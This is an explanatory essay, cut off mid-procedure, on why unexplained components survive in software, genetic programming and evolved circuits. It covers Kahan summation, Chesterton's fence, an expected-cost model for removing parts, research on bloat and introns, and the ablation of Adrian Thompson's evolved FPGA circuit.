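# Retaining opaque code because it works: how unexplained components persist in evolved, engineered and learned systems

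## Why a working system can contain parts nobody understands

Programs, electronic circuits and trained neural networks often contain parts whose purpose nobody can state. Engineers added some of these parts without leaving an explanation. Others came from an automatic search that varied a design at random and kept whatever scored well, so no explanation ever existed. The system still works and people rely on it. Removing an unexplained part would make it slightly tidier but could break something.

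The problem already fits into six lines. This program, in the language Python, adds up a list of numbers:

```python
total, carry = 0.0, 0.0
for x in readings:
    y = x - carry
    new = total + y
    carry = (new - total) - y
    total = new
```

The fifth line looks useless because the line above it sets `new` to `total + y`, so `new - total` should equal `y` and `carry` should always be zero. A programmer could delete the line, run the program on a list of whole-number prices and get exactly the same total as before, but that test wouldn't show whether the line is needed for other inputs.

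Whether the fifth line matters depends on the numbers. A computer keeps about sixteen significant digits of a number of this type and rounds off the rest. Suppose the list begins with 10,000,000,000,000,000, followed by a thousand ones. Near a number that large, the machine can store only even whole numbers, so adding 1 leaves the total unchanged. Without the fifth line, all thousand ones are lost. With it, `carry` holds the 1 that the rounding dropped (with its sign reversed), the next pass puts it back, and the program produces the correct total, 10,000,000,000,001,000. William Kahan published the method in 1965. The line looks useless because the algebra that cancels it out holds only for exact numbers. Some compilers have an option that lets them treat rounded arithmetic as exact, and with it they may delete the line themselves.

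A *component* is any part that someone can remove or disable separately, such as a line of code, a function, a logic cell on a chip, a weight in a neural network, or a file that describes a skill to an AI agent. A component is *opaque* when the people who maintain the system cannot say what it contributes to the system's behaviour. Opacity therefore depends partly on who those people are, so the fifth line is opaque to the tidying programmer but clear to a numerical analyst. *Ablation* means removing or disabling a component and measuring what changes, as the programmer did with the list of prices.

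An ablation is meant to show whether a component is inert, needed or dormant. A component is *inert* if removing it changes nothing under any condition the system will meet, *needed* if removing it damages behaviour under ordinary conditions, and *dormant* if removing it makes a difference only under some other conditions. The fifth line can be any of these. It is inert in a shop that only ever adds whole numbers of pence and never gets near nine quadrillion of them. It is needed in a physics simulation that adds millions of tiny increments to a large sum. It is dormant in a shop that will one day feed the program a different kind of data, and nothing in the six lines distinguishes that shop from the first.

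### How unexplained parts survive

An *evaluator* is the test or fitness function (a formula that gives each candidate a score) used to decide whether a candidate stays. Examples are a programmer's test suite and the score in a simulated-evolution experiment. The evaluator scores the whole system, and the score doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the system's components. Write f(S) for the score of a system S, and f(S − c) for its score without component c. The evaluator gives a reason to remove c only if f(S − c) is higher than f(S). A component that does no measurable harm therefore stays unless there is some other pressure to remove it, such as a penalty on size or a shortage of memory.

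The word "measurable" matters in that argument. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write code, points out that a test checks only behaviour that somebody has encoded. Two repairs can produce the same expected output in different ways, one of which breaks a rule that nobody wrote into the repository, and the output alone won't show which one. Patheos' *Chesterton's Fence* gives an example from cooking. The Tukanoans of the Amazon spend an enormous amount of time preparing cassava, a starchy root. The work removes both bitterness and cyanide, but an observer could easily conclude that it removes only bitterness and that some steps can be skipped. A cook who judged a shorter recipe by its taste would be using a test that doesn't measure cyanide.

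An opaque part can persist by any of four routes, or by several at once:

- *Drift.* A component with no effect on the score passes by chance from one version to the next along the *lineage*, the chain of versions from a starting program or model to a later one.
- *Protection against harmful change.* Where random edits strike a program, a stretch that does nothing can absorb edits that would have broken something useful, so a program that carries padding may leave more working descendants; in genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, the name for code with no effect on the output is *intron*.
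- *Entrenchment.* A component becomes needed because later parts have come to depend on it, even if it improved nothing when it arrived.
- *The cost of checking.* Finding out what the component does would take more effort than anyone expects to save by removing it.

### Chesterton's fence

The usual argument for leaving unexplained things alone is older than software. In *The Thing* (1929), the English essayist G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence or gate across a road because he sees no use in it. A wiser reformer refuses, but may let him destroy it once he can explain its use. Chesterton's premise is that "The gate or fence did not grow there." Somebody put it up, presumably for a reason, and we cannot judge whether the reason was good until we know what it was. The passage comes from the chapter "The Drift from Domesticity" (Society of G.K. Chesterton, *Taking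 a Fence Down*), where Chesterton goes on to defend the family household against people who, he thought, had never asked what it was for.

Chesterton accepted that a fence could be removed once someone understood why it was there. He allowed that a person who knows how an institution arose may find that its purposes were bad, that they have become bad, or that it no longer serves them. In Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence*, Kevin Corcoran makes this point against people who cite the fence to defend existing regulations. He argues that a critic who already understands a regulation has met Chesterton's demand.

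Chesterton's argument about the fence assumes that someone had a reason for building it, which is a less reliable assumption for code. If an automatic search produced a component, no one had a reason for it, so asking what the builder intended won't explain it, although the component may still do something important. Even where a person did have a reason, it can be out of date. The part may no longer be needed, or other parts may have come to depend on it. *Accidentally Load Bearing* (2023), the title of a blog post that starts from Chesterton's passage, is a good name for the second case, where knowing why a part was added, for one purpose or for none, would not reveal what now depends on it.

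The larger gap is that Chesterton gives no rule for when an inquiry takes more effort than it is worth. Burget (2022), in *Chesterton's Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish*, compared the fence with a story from *The Periodic Table*, the memoir of the Italian chemist Primo Levi. An old varnish recipe called for slices of onion in the boiling linseed oil. Levi learned from an older colleague that varnish-makers without thermometers had once known the oil was hot enough when the onion fried. Burget concluded that both stories teach us to understand before acting. In a reply to the post, Adam Zerner observed that investigation takes time and energy, and that there are far more puzzling things than hours to spend on them, so the answer to "should we investigate?" must usually be no. Another commenter noted that one can make the varnish without the onion and test it, without ever learning what the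 onion was for.

Another story in Levi's chapter, which the essayist Gwern quoted at length in the same discussion, shows the possible harm of leaving such a question unanswered. A young chemist named Bruni found that the formula for an anti-rust paint included ammonium chloride, which tends to corrode iron rather than protect it. The veterans told him that it had always been there and must have some use, and that one should be careful about removing it because "one never knows". The factory had used the formula for at least ten years and was making at least twenty or thirty tons of the paint a month. Levi knew the reason because he had added the salt himself, to rescue paint made with a bad supply of chromate. Since then, the bad chromate had left the market, Levi had left the factory, and his report had disappeared. He judged that the salt was now useless and "probably a bit harmful", though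 his memoir gives no measurement of the harm. Chesterton's wiser reformer would have sent Bruni away to think about the salt's purpose, but Bruni could not have recovered the missing report by thinking.

### When removal pays

The argument doesn't weigh the cost of keeping the fence against the cost of rebuilding it. *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected*, a set of personal notes, compares them roughly. A fence that costs nothing to maintain can stay. If it costs a million a year to maintain and would cost a million to rebuild, tearing it down is a reasonable bet, because one year without needing the fence saves enough to rebuild it.

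The same reasoning fits in one line. Fix a period, say the coming year, and let

- *p* be the chance that the component is needed, counting a dormant component as needed if the conditions in which it matters will arrive during the period;
- *D* be the damage from wrongly removing it;
- *M* be the upkeep: the time people spend reading it, testing it and working around it;
- *q* be the chance that keeping it causes an accident;
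- *H* be the cost of that accident.

Removing the component costs *pD* on average, and keeping it costs *M* + *qH*. So remove it when

*pD* < *M* + *qH*.

This compares averages, so an organisation that *D* would bankrupt should want a wider margin. People also reason this way without numbers. *On the Maintenance of Classic Modula-2 Compilers* (2018), which recommends changes to the programming language Modula-2, weighs the severity of an offending feature, how often people use it, and the effort of updating the programs that its removal would break. These correspond roughly to *qH*, *p* and *D* respectively.

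In a hypothetical example, a billing program contains a function that nobody can explain. Its maintainers estimate a 10 per cent chance (*p*) that removing it would cause damage, which they put at £50,000 (*D*). Upkeep is £1,000 a year, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the function will cause an accident costing £100,000. The expected cost of removal is 0.10 × £50,000 = £5,000, compared with £1,000 + 0.02 × £100,000 = £3,000 for keeping it. The maintainers should therefore keep the function unless *p* falls below 6 per cent, the point at which the two costs are equal.

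Now the keepers run a cheap ablation test. They disable the function in a copy of the system and recompute a month of ordinary bills. Suppose that this would expose a needed function nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. If the bills come out unchanged, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

new *p* = (0.10 × 0.1) / (0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011.

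After a clean test, removing the function costs about £550 on average, so it should go. Without the test, the best choice is to keep it, at a cost of £3,000. With the test, there is a 91 per cent chance of a clean result followed by removal, which contributes £500 of expected damage, and a 9 per cent chance that the test shows the function is needed and it stays, which contributes £270. The expected total is £770, so the test is worth running if it costs less than £2,230.

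That result depends heavily on the nine-in-ten figure, and keepers can be badly wrong about it. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a checker that counted violations and reported a pass when it found none, even when it had skipped the only file it was given. The checker's author had read the code several times without noticing the fault, and found it by running the checker. If a checker examined nothing, a clean ablation result from it leaves *p* at 10 per cent.

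A test can also be sound but too narrow. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) had language models write network software from a written specification, then attacked the software. Deleting the specification's rule on overlapping fragments raised successful overlap attacks from 0 of 84 runs to 4 of 76. First-fragment attacks, which a different rule covers, also rose, from 3 of 42 to 6 of 39. Deleting the first-fragment rule instead raised successful overlap attacks from 0 of 84 to 2 of 78. Chance alone could easily produce these two side effects, so they are only a hint, but they are still a reason to rerun every test after removing a part, even tests that seem unrelated to it.

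Dormant components are a harder problem, because a better test of the same kind does not help. Go back to the billing function and split the 10 per cent: a 4 per cent chance that it is needed for ordinary bills, and a 6 per cent chance that it is dormant, perhaps because it matters only when a tax rate changes in mid-month. The recomputed month contains no such change. After a clean result,

new *p* = (0.04 × 0.1 + 0.06) / (0.04 × 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.90) ≈ 0.066,

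removal costs about £3,320, and the function should stay. A perfect test on ordinary bills would bring *p* down only to 6.25 per cent, still above the 6 per cent line. The chance that the function is dormant has even risen slightly, since the clean result counts against the rival possibility that it is needed every day. And because neither outcome would change the decision, the test is worth nothing here, however cheap it is. The keepers would have to test under the conditions in which the function matters, and to pick those they need some of the understanding that the test was supposed to replace.

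*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a case from a public tool that its author maintains. The tool frees disk space on the machines that build and test software for projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. One of its options deleted the swap file, the disk space an operating system uses when memory runs short. Builds that fit in memory run just as well without the file, but others can fail with symptoms that don't point to the cause, and one user spent "a couple of days" tracing the failure to this option. This is a single user's report, relayed by the maintainer, but it shows why *D* tends to be large for dormant parts. The failure comes well after the removal and does not resemble it. The project decided to leave the option off by default and recorded its reasons. A first draft of that decision also recommended switching off a second option, until a collaborator checked the code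 and found that it had been off by default since 2022.

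## Code without effect in genetic programming

The maintainers of that disk-space tool could check its code and find a change they had forgotten. Programs produced by genetic programming have no author to ask, but researchers can still measure how much of a program's code does nothing. They have disagreed since the 1990s about why this useless code grows.

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, set out the method in his book *Genetic Programming* (1992). The usual version stores each program as a tree. The inner nodes are operations such as + or ×, the branches under a node supply its inputs, and the leaves are variables and constants. A run goes like this:

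1. The computer builds a population of random trees. Koza used between 500 and 10,000 of them, according to *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly's book on artificial evolution.
2. The evaluator runs every tree on a fixed set of test inputs and scores how close the outputs come to the right answers.
3. Selection picks the parents. In one common scheme, the tournament, the computer draws a few trees at random and the best scorer among them becomes a parent.
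4. Crossover makes a child. It copies the first parent, cuts off a branch at a random point, and grafts on a random branch from the second parent. Some systems also use mutation, which replaces a node or a branch with new random material.
5. The children replace the parents, and the cycle starts again. Koza's populations usually reached a decent program in about 50 generations.

No step checks whether a given branch does anything.

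### A branch that cannot matter

A program that computes x + (y − y) has a tree with + at the top, the leaf x on the left, and a minus node on the right with two leaves, both y. The right-hand branch is an intron because y − y is always zero, so the program outputs x. This intron is fragile, because if crossover replaces the first y with z, the branch becomes z − y and the output changes.

One more multiplication gives a sturdier intron, x + (y − y) × (z + 3):

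```
      +
    /   \
   x     ×
       /   \
      −     +
     / \   / \
    y   y z   3
```

The multiplication node now receives zero from its left side, so it outputs zero whatever number arrives from the right. Crossover can replace z + 3, or any part of it, with a branch from another program, and the output is still x. Three of the tree's nine nodes are in the z + 3 branch, so a random cut lands there one time in three. If that branch grew to 91 nodes, the cut would land there 91 times in 97.

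Nordin and Banzhaf (1995), in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, call a block an *absolute intron* if it has no effect on the output and crossover inside it does no harm. Their example is a block that runs only if 2 is less than 1. They also distinguish introns that don't affect the output for any valid input from *local* introns, which don't affect it for the test cases but can for other inputs. Suppose the task is to square a number and the tests are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A program that returns x × x when x is below 4, and 0 + 0 otherwise, scores perfectly. The second branch is dormant. It gives the wrong answer from 4 upwards, but it never runs during the tests, so the program gets the same score as it would if the branch were inert.

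### The early surprise

Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recall in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* that the first results baffled many researchers. Koza reported in 1992, and Peter Angeline in 1994, that a large share of the evolved code had no effect on what the programs did. In long enough runs, the overwhelming majority of the code had no effect. Angeline, who thinks his chapter was the first to connect the extra code with biological introns, viewed it favourably, arguing that introns emerge because they protect a developing program from crossover. Others called it *bloat*, a less flattering word that means growth in size without a matching gain in performance.

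Koza bred a formula to decide which of two intertwined spirals each of about 200 points lay on. The run started with 10,000 random formulas and ended with one that classified every point correctly. That formula, as printed in *Out of Control*, contains redundant code. It divides y by itself in two places, which equals 1, and in five places it adds the same two constants where the single number −0.285 would do. Koza eventually worked out what the program was doing by going back through its ancestors. He also found that his runs often left a faulty section in place and added another section that corrected for it.

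Evolved code can be hard to understand for reasons other than introns. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) bred minimal sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put a list in order. He also bred "parasites", test lists that did well when the sorters failed, to keep the population from settling on a mediocre design. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer* (Web of Stories, 2016), Hillis said that his evolved sorting programs were much more efficient than anything he could write himself. He could see every line, but he couldn't explain why that sequence of instructions sorted numbers perfectly, and he suspected that no explanation people would find satisfying exists.

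This account rests only on Hillis's recollection decades later, and someone else might have found an explanation. But Hillis was selecting for short programs, which leaves little room for code without effect. Most of the steps were probably needed, and he still couldn't say what each contributed. Removing introns therefore won't necessarily make the remaining code clear.

### Why padding might spread

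Nordin and Banzhaf gave the protection argument a formula. It estimates what share of the next generation will behave like a given program:

```
next share ≈ present share × (f / F) × (1 − p_c × (C_e / C_a) × p_d)
```

The symbols mean:

- f is the program's fitness, with higher values better, and F is the average fitness of the population;
- p_c is the probability that a selected program undergoes crossover;
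- C_e is the effective complexity, the size of the part that affects the output;
- C_a is the absolute complexity, the size of the whole program;
- p_d is the probability that a crossover in the effective part makes the program worse.

The ratio C_e/C_a is the chance that a random cut hits working code. The fraction of copies that crossover ruins is this ratio multiplied by the chance that crossover happens and the chance that a hit does damage. The last bracket is the fraction that survives.

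For a program with 20 effective nodes, p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8, the bracket without padding is 1 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.28. Adding 80 nodes that do nothing raises it to 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.856. The padded program therefore leaves about three times as many working copies, although both programs receive the same score from the evaluator. Further padding helps less. Increasing the total from 100 to 1,000 nodes raises the bracket to about 0.986, a gain of only 15 per cent.

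A program can also improve its odds of spreading by having fewer effective nodes. Suppose a program has fitness 10 and 20 effective nodes out of 40. Nordin and Banzhaf call fitness times the bracket *effective fitness*, which here is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4. A variant loses eight effective nodes and one point of fitness, leaving 12 effective nodes out of 32. Its effective fitness is 9 × 0.73 = 6.57, so the less fit program spreads faster. Nordin and Banzhaf consider this undesirable in most applications, because the run can settle on a short, incomplete solution instead of a longer, complete one.

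They tested the argument by evolving a polynomial from ten test cases, using a population of 2,000 programs for a simple machine with 32-bit instructions. To measure effective length, they ablated one instruction at a time, replacing it with one that does nothing and running the program again. If every output stayed the same, they counted the original instruction as an intron. Fitness improved quickly until about the seventh generation, and then the effective length began to fall. Later the total length grew exponentially while the effective length stayed small. As introns accumulated, destructive crossovers became less common, as the formula predicts.

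Nordin and Banzhaf point out that ablating single instructions can miss code that has no effect. If one instruction adds 1 to a register and the next subtracts 1 from it, removing either one changes the output, so both look necessary although together they do nothing. They found few such pairs. The method can also make necessary code look unnecessary. If a program sets a register to 5 twice in a row, either instruction can be removed without changing the output, but the program still needs one of them.

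Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1995) further support the idea that introns help. In *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, they deliberately added introns to programs and found that these could improve fitness, performance on new data and computing time. The added introns also partly replaced those that usually arise on their own, which suggests that the natural ones are useful too.

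### Does protection explain the growth?

Padding could protect programs even if that protection is not why they grow. Under two alternative explanations of bloat, programs would grow even if they gained nothing from being protected.

The first is *removal bias*. Crossover can safely remove a branch from an inert region only if the whole branch lies inside that region, which limits the size of the branch. But it can insert a branch of any size there without harm. The children that survive have therefore gained, on average, more code than they lost.

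The other is *drift*. For any given behaviour, there are far more long programs than short ones. Only one single-node tree outputs x, for example, but countless padded trees also do. Once a run stops finding improvements, selection keeps replacing programs with equally good ones, and the population drifts towards the sizes that most such programs have. Banzhaf and Bakurov trace this account to work by William Langdon and Riccardo Poli in 1998.

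Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn compared protection, removal bias and drift in 2002. They added mutations that replaced one node with another. These mutations don't change the size of the tree, so they can't lengthen programs directly, yet the programs grew faster. Soule and Heckendorn took this as strong evidence for protection. They also found that children tended to do worse when crossover removed a larger branch, while the size of the added branch mattered much less. Removal bias predicts this difference, and they thought it counted against drift.

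Banzhaf and Bakurov found a similar effect in 2024. Trees grew larger with 80 per cent mutation and 20 per cent crossover than with the proportions reversed, although they had expected more bloat when crossover dominated. They concluded that mutation was the more destructive operator on their problems and that bloat protected against it. Their evidence is weaker than Soule and Heckendorn's because their mutation operator replaced whole branches, which could itself change a tree's size.

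Sean Luke's results are the hardest to reconcile with the protection explanation. In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, Luke (2000) stopped the spread of *inviable code*, the kind of intron that has no effect whatever crossover puts into it. The trees grew faster, although they should have grown more slowly if inviable code caused the growth. Luke argued that trees grow for some other reason, and that the increase in inviable code is one result of that growth.

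Luke later proposed a reason in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003). A change far from the root of a tree is less likely to hurt the child, since many operations lie between the change and the output. Deep cuts also tend to remove small branches. The surviving children are therefore disproportionately those that lost a small branch, and the branch they received in its place is larger on average. Bigger parents offer deeper places to cut, which keeps the process going. The effective-fitness formula can accommodate this if p_d falls with depth. Even a tree with no introns would then gain from size. If p_d fell to 0.4, half the earlier value, the tree's bracketed term would rise from 0.28 to 0.64.

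Other evidence falls between these positions. Harries and Smith (1998), in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, found that introns are only one cause of code growth, and that removing them slowed growth without stopping it. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, explain growth without appealing to protection. They studied programs written as lists of instructions and measured how many edits separate each program from the best one. At a given distance, adding instructions is more likely to produce a better child than removing them. The search for better programs is therefore enough to cause growth, and some of the added code may never turn out to be useful.

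Pure drift is the easiest of these explanations to reject. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, Walter Tackett found in 1994 that bloat was proportional to selection pressure and disappeared when the run ignored fitness. That doesn't refute the version in which selection removes the worse children and the survivors drift among equals, because that version also needs selection. Luke's result and the protection argument may be partly about different things. Luke blocked one type of intron in trees, while Nordin and Banzhaf used linear programs, which have no root, so a cut has no depth. Longer runs later showed that in trees a different kind of useless code can provide most of the protection.

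### A hundred thousand generations

Most experiments stop after about a hundred generations. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, studied what happens when they continue. His programs had to solve a small logic problem, the six-input multiplexer, in which two of the inputs select which of the other four to pass on as the output. The evaluator tested all 64 possible input combinations, so the programs could contain no dormant code, which has no effect in the tests but would change the output for some untested input.

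The main runs used 500 trees, tournaments of seven, and crossover without mutation. In the first run, every tree had a perfect score by generation 312, but the trees kept growing. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the effective code of the whole population fitted into 721 nodes, 0.2 per cent of the total. Almost every tree shared the same 82 effective nodes, clustered around the root.

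The shelter around this core was mostly not made of introns in the narrow sense. Langdon found that it consisted of *constants*, branches that give the same output on every test even though their leaves vary. They arise because logic operations lose information. He measured the loss as entropy,

```
S = −64 × (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)
```

where p is the fraction of the 64 tests on which a node outputs true, and q is the fraction on which it outputs false. An input is true half the time, so its entropy is 64 bits. Combine two different inputs with AND, and the result is true a quarter of the time, which leaves 51.92 bits. Further operations usually lose more and can never restore what is gone. In a deep enough branch the entropy often reaches zero, and from there on nothing below that point can reach the output. Unlike the sheltered branch in x + (y − y) × (z + 3), such a branch can be broken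 by an edit, but this seldom happens.

In Langdon's counts for the 500 generations after generation 312, crossover changed 99.6 per cent of the children only in code below a constant. That is 498 of the 500 children in each generation, and on average 1.9 of them lost their perfect score. The other two children had changes elsewhere, and on average 0.8 of them lost it. Children with changes elsewhere were therefore about a hundred times as likely to lose their perfect score (40 per cent against 0.4 per cent).

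The same run also allows a comparison between protection and removal bias. Langdon collected 6,695 children that scored below perfect although both parents had perfect scores. Of these children, 51 per cent were smaller than the parent that supplied their root and 30 per cent were larger, so damaging crossovers tended to remove more code than they added. But 90 per cent of those parents were smaller than the population average, and this difference was much greater than any reduction from crossover. Small trees had damaged children mainly because crossover was more likely to cut into their core.

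This suggests a limit to bloat. With N trees of size C_a, each containing a core of size C_e, crossover should hit the core about N × C_e/C_a times per generation. Once that number falls well below one, almost every child is as good as its parents, selection has nothing to choose between, and the trees are as likely to shrink as to grow. The turning point should come near

```
tree size ≈ population size × core size
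```

or 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes in the main experiment, where 497 was the average size of the effective code.

Langdon tested the limit in ten runs of 100,000 generations, with only 50 trees in each and no cap on size. He expected it to be about 25,000 nodes. The trees did stop growing, but the largest in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. By the end, the average size had fallen to between 0.01 and 6 per cent of that maximum. Across all the runs, the median of the average tree size was 42,507 nodes, within a factor of two of the prediction. Only two of the ten runs solved the problem, so the size of the core was a guess.

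The multiplexer is a special case because a program with a perfect score can't improve further. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, had programs approximate a polynomial, where the error can keep shrinking, and ran some populations for a million generations. In populations of 4,000 trees, fitness kept improving for thousands of generations, with between 389 and 3,583 separate improvements per run, though the improvements got smaller. Huge quantities of code without effect therefore didn't stop the search. They may have slowed it, but a good approximation also becomes harder to improve, and the results can't separate the two effects.

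Crossover produced trees of almost 400 million nodes, and seven of the eleven longest runs ended because a server with 46 gigabytes of memory ran out. In ten of those eleven runs, the trees repeatedly grew past 64 million nodes and then collapsed. In the remaining run, more than 90 per cent of the trees shrank to five nodes.

### Separating the code that works

The share of useless code varies widely with the length of the run and the method of counting. Banzhaf and Bakurov measured it on five practical prediction problems, including the strength of concrete and the heating needs of buildings. They ran populations of 100 trees for 100 generations, repeated this 30 times, and extracted the effective part of each tree during the runs.

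Their algorithm records the output of every branch on all the training cases. When two branches agree on every case, it can replace the larger with the smaller. For example, it matches x + x + x with 3 × x, even in distant parts of the tree. The reduced trees were two to three times smaller than the originals, so at least a third of the nodes in the original trees counted as working code, compared with less than 1 per cent in Langdon's trees from generation 400. The reduced trees also started to show signs of bloat after about 20 generations. Removing all the code that has no effect therefore doesn't remove all the growth, which fits Luke's view better than a pure intron theory.

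Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried a looser version, in which a smaller branch could replace a larger one if their outputs were merely close. The trees shrank by a factor of 10 to 20. The average program improved on both training and new data, but the best programs, which are the ones a user would want to keep, got worse. At the coarser settings, the best programs made virtually no progress. In one example, the algorithm cut an elite program down to a single node, which was of little use for prediction.

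### What it costs to keep programs small

The usual remedy is to penalize program size in the fitness function. For example, *PGU-SGP* (2025) evolves rules for scheduling trucks at a container terminal. It applies a fixed penalty for every node in a rule's tree, because short rules are easier for people to read and adapt.

Nordin and Banzhaf's formula shows what such a penalty does. Subtract P × C_a from the effective fitness, where P is the penalty per node. For a program with 20 effective nodes, fitness 100, and p_c and p_d as before, this gives

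```
effective fitness = 100 × (1 − 14.4 / C_a) − P × C_a
```

which is highest when C_a is the square root of 1,440/P. A penalty of 0.1 per node makes 120 nodes the best size, and a penalty of 0.4 makes it 60. But the penalty falls on useful nodes too. Suppose the next improvement needs ten more working nodes and would raise fitness by 3. At 0.1 per node it costs 1 and is worth having. At 0.4 it costs 4, and the run will tend to reject it.

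In Nordin and Banzhaf's experiments, a moderate constant penalty removed the introns completely after some generations, but the run no longer reached an optimal solution. A tight cap on program size sometimes made runs faster but often made them fail in the same way. According to *Out of Control*, Koza got simple but mediocre or poor programs when he rewarded brevity from the start, and he had some evidence that it was better to find a working program first and shorten it afterwards. Nordin and Banzhaf likewise proposed a penalty that could increase towards the end of a run.

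Besides saving memory and keeping programs neat, size penalties may reduce overfitting. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse an evolved formula can do on new data than on its training data. One term in that limit is the logarithm of the number of tree structures that the size and depth budgets allow. A larger budget allows more structures, and so more formulas that fit the training data by luck. An intron with no effect on any input can't cause such overfitting, because it never changes a prediction. The risk comes from local introns and from the extra formulas a search can reach when formulas can grow larger. A size penalty restrains that growth, though a higher upper limit doesn't necessarily mean a larger actual error.

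Introns may, however, be useful raw material. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) says researchers believe introns help because variation can turn them into something new. The paper concerns a variant that encodes each program as a grid of fixed length, so introns can fill the unused space but can't make the program longer. The fixed length limits memory use, but the user has to choose it. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping programs only as large as necessary and changing several instructions at once. Their advice is based on a mathematical analysis of one simple operator and may not apply to other kinds of edit, such as those in searches where a language model proposes the changes and programs can also grow.

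Pruning a copy avoids most of these problems. Banzhaf and Bakurov left the padding in the evolving trees and simplified duplicates for people to read. Even their exact simplification compares branches only on the training cases, to five decimal places. In the squaring program with tests from 0 to 3, it would replace the whole tree with x × x, because the two agree on every test. This would fix the program, because the discarded branch gives wrong answers from 4 upwards. But the simplification could also remove a branch that handled those larger numbers correctly, and the training score would not change.

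## Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit and its unconnected cells

The source code of a program tree is enough to prove that some branches cannot affect the output, such as a branch that is multiplied by zero. A circuit diagram cannot prove the same about part of a chip, because it shows only the wires. The parts also share a power supply and sit close enough together to disturb one another, so a part with no wire to the output may still affect it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known example, a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s and then disabled piece by piece.

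### Breeding a circuit on a real chip

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can rewrite at any time. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, has a 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, or use one input to choose between two others, and can send the result to any of its four neighbours. It can also pass a neighbour's signal through while computing something else. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, described each circuit. No setting of those bits could damage the chip, so the search could test any string.

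The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks until the wave repeats, but Thompson provided no clock and no timing parts outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the 1 kHz wave repeats every 1,000,000 nanoseconds and the 10 kHz wave every 100,000. Many people thought a hundred such cells couldn't do the task.

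The search started from 50 random strings. In each generation, the best string passed on unchanged, and the other 49 places went to the offspring of parents chosen by rank. Crossover took place with probability 0.7, and mutation flipped 2.7 bits per string on average. To score a string, the computer loaded it into the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, took one reading per burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

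```
fitness = | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |
```

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so a circuit could go high for either tone.

The odd-looking constants k₁ and k₂ correct a small flaw in the measurement. A circuit that only copies its input to its output is useless for this task, but its readings were about 0.7 per cent higher for the 1 kHz tone. With equal constants, that difference gave these circuits a little fitness, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson chose values that gave them a score of zero. In earlier attempts, he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those attempts failed, and he concluded that the evaluator had to reward very small improvements.

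At five seconds per circuit, the run took two to three weeks. An oscilloscope showed what the best circuit of each generation was doing:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz; still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly high for 1 kHz; still a copy for 10 kHz |
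| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz; high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct for both, with rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct for both, with no visible spikes |

Progress was uneven. The neat response to the 1 kHz tone at generation 1,100 had disappeared by generation 1,400, and later the two output levels swapped. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took that generation's best circuit as the final one.

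Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is physically a small group of transistors with very high amplification. Designers of digital chips follow rules that give each gate time to settle at fully on or fully off. The main rule is that a signal may loop back to its starting point only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock. Thompson's circuit had many loops and no clock to control them, so its cells could also work at voltages between on and off, where the usual logical description no longer applies.

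### Tracing the wires, then clamping the cells

To find the parts that mattered, Thompson first traced every route through wires and cells that led to the output, and discarded everything else. He counted a cell's input as connected even if the cell's logical function ignored it, because nobody knew how these cells behaved inside unclocked loops. About half of the cells and wires remained.

He then tested the cells themselves, by ablation. Each cell contains a one-bit memory that the evolved circuit had not used. Thompson could write a 0 or a 1 into it and make the cell output that value permanently, which he called *clamping* the cell. (Researchers ablate parts of trained neural networks in a similar way.) He was looking for the largest set of cells that he could clamp all at once without harming the behaviour, and a program searched for it:

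1. Pick a cell at random and clamp it to a random value.
2. Measure the fitness, using a longer test than during evolution so that small losses show up.
3. If the fitness has dropped, release the cell. Otherwise leave it clamped.
4. Repeat with another cell.

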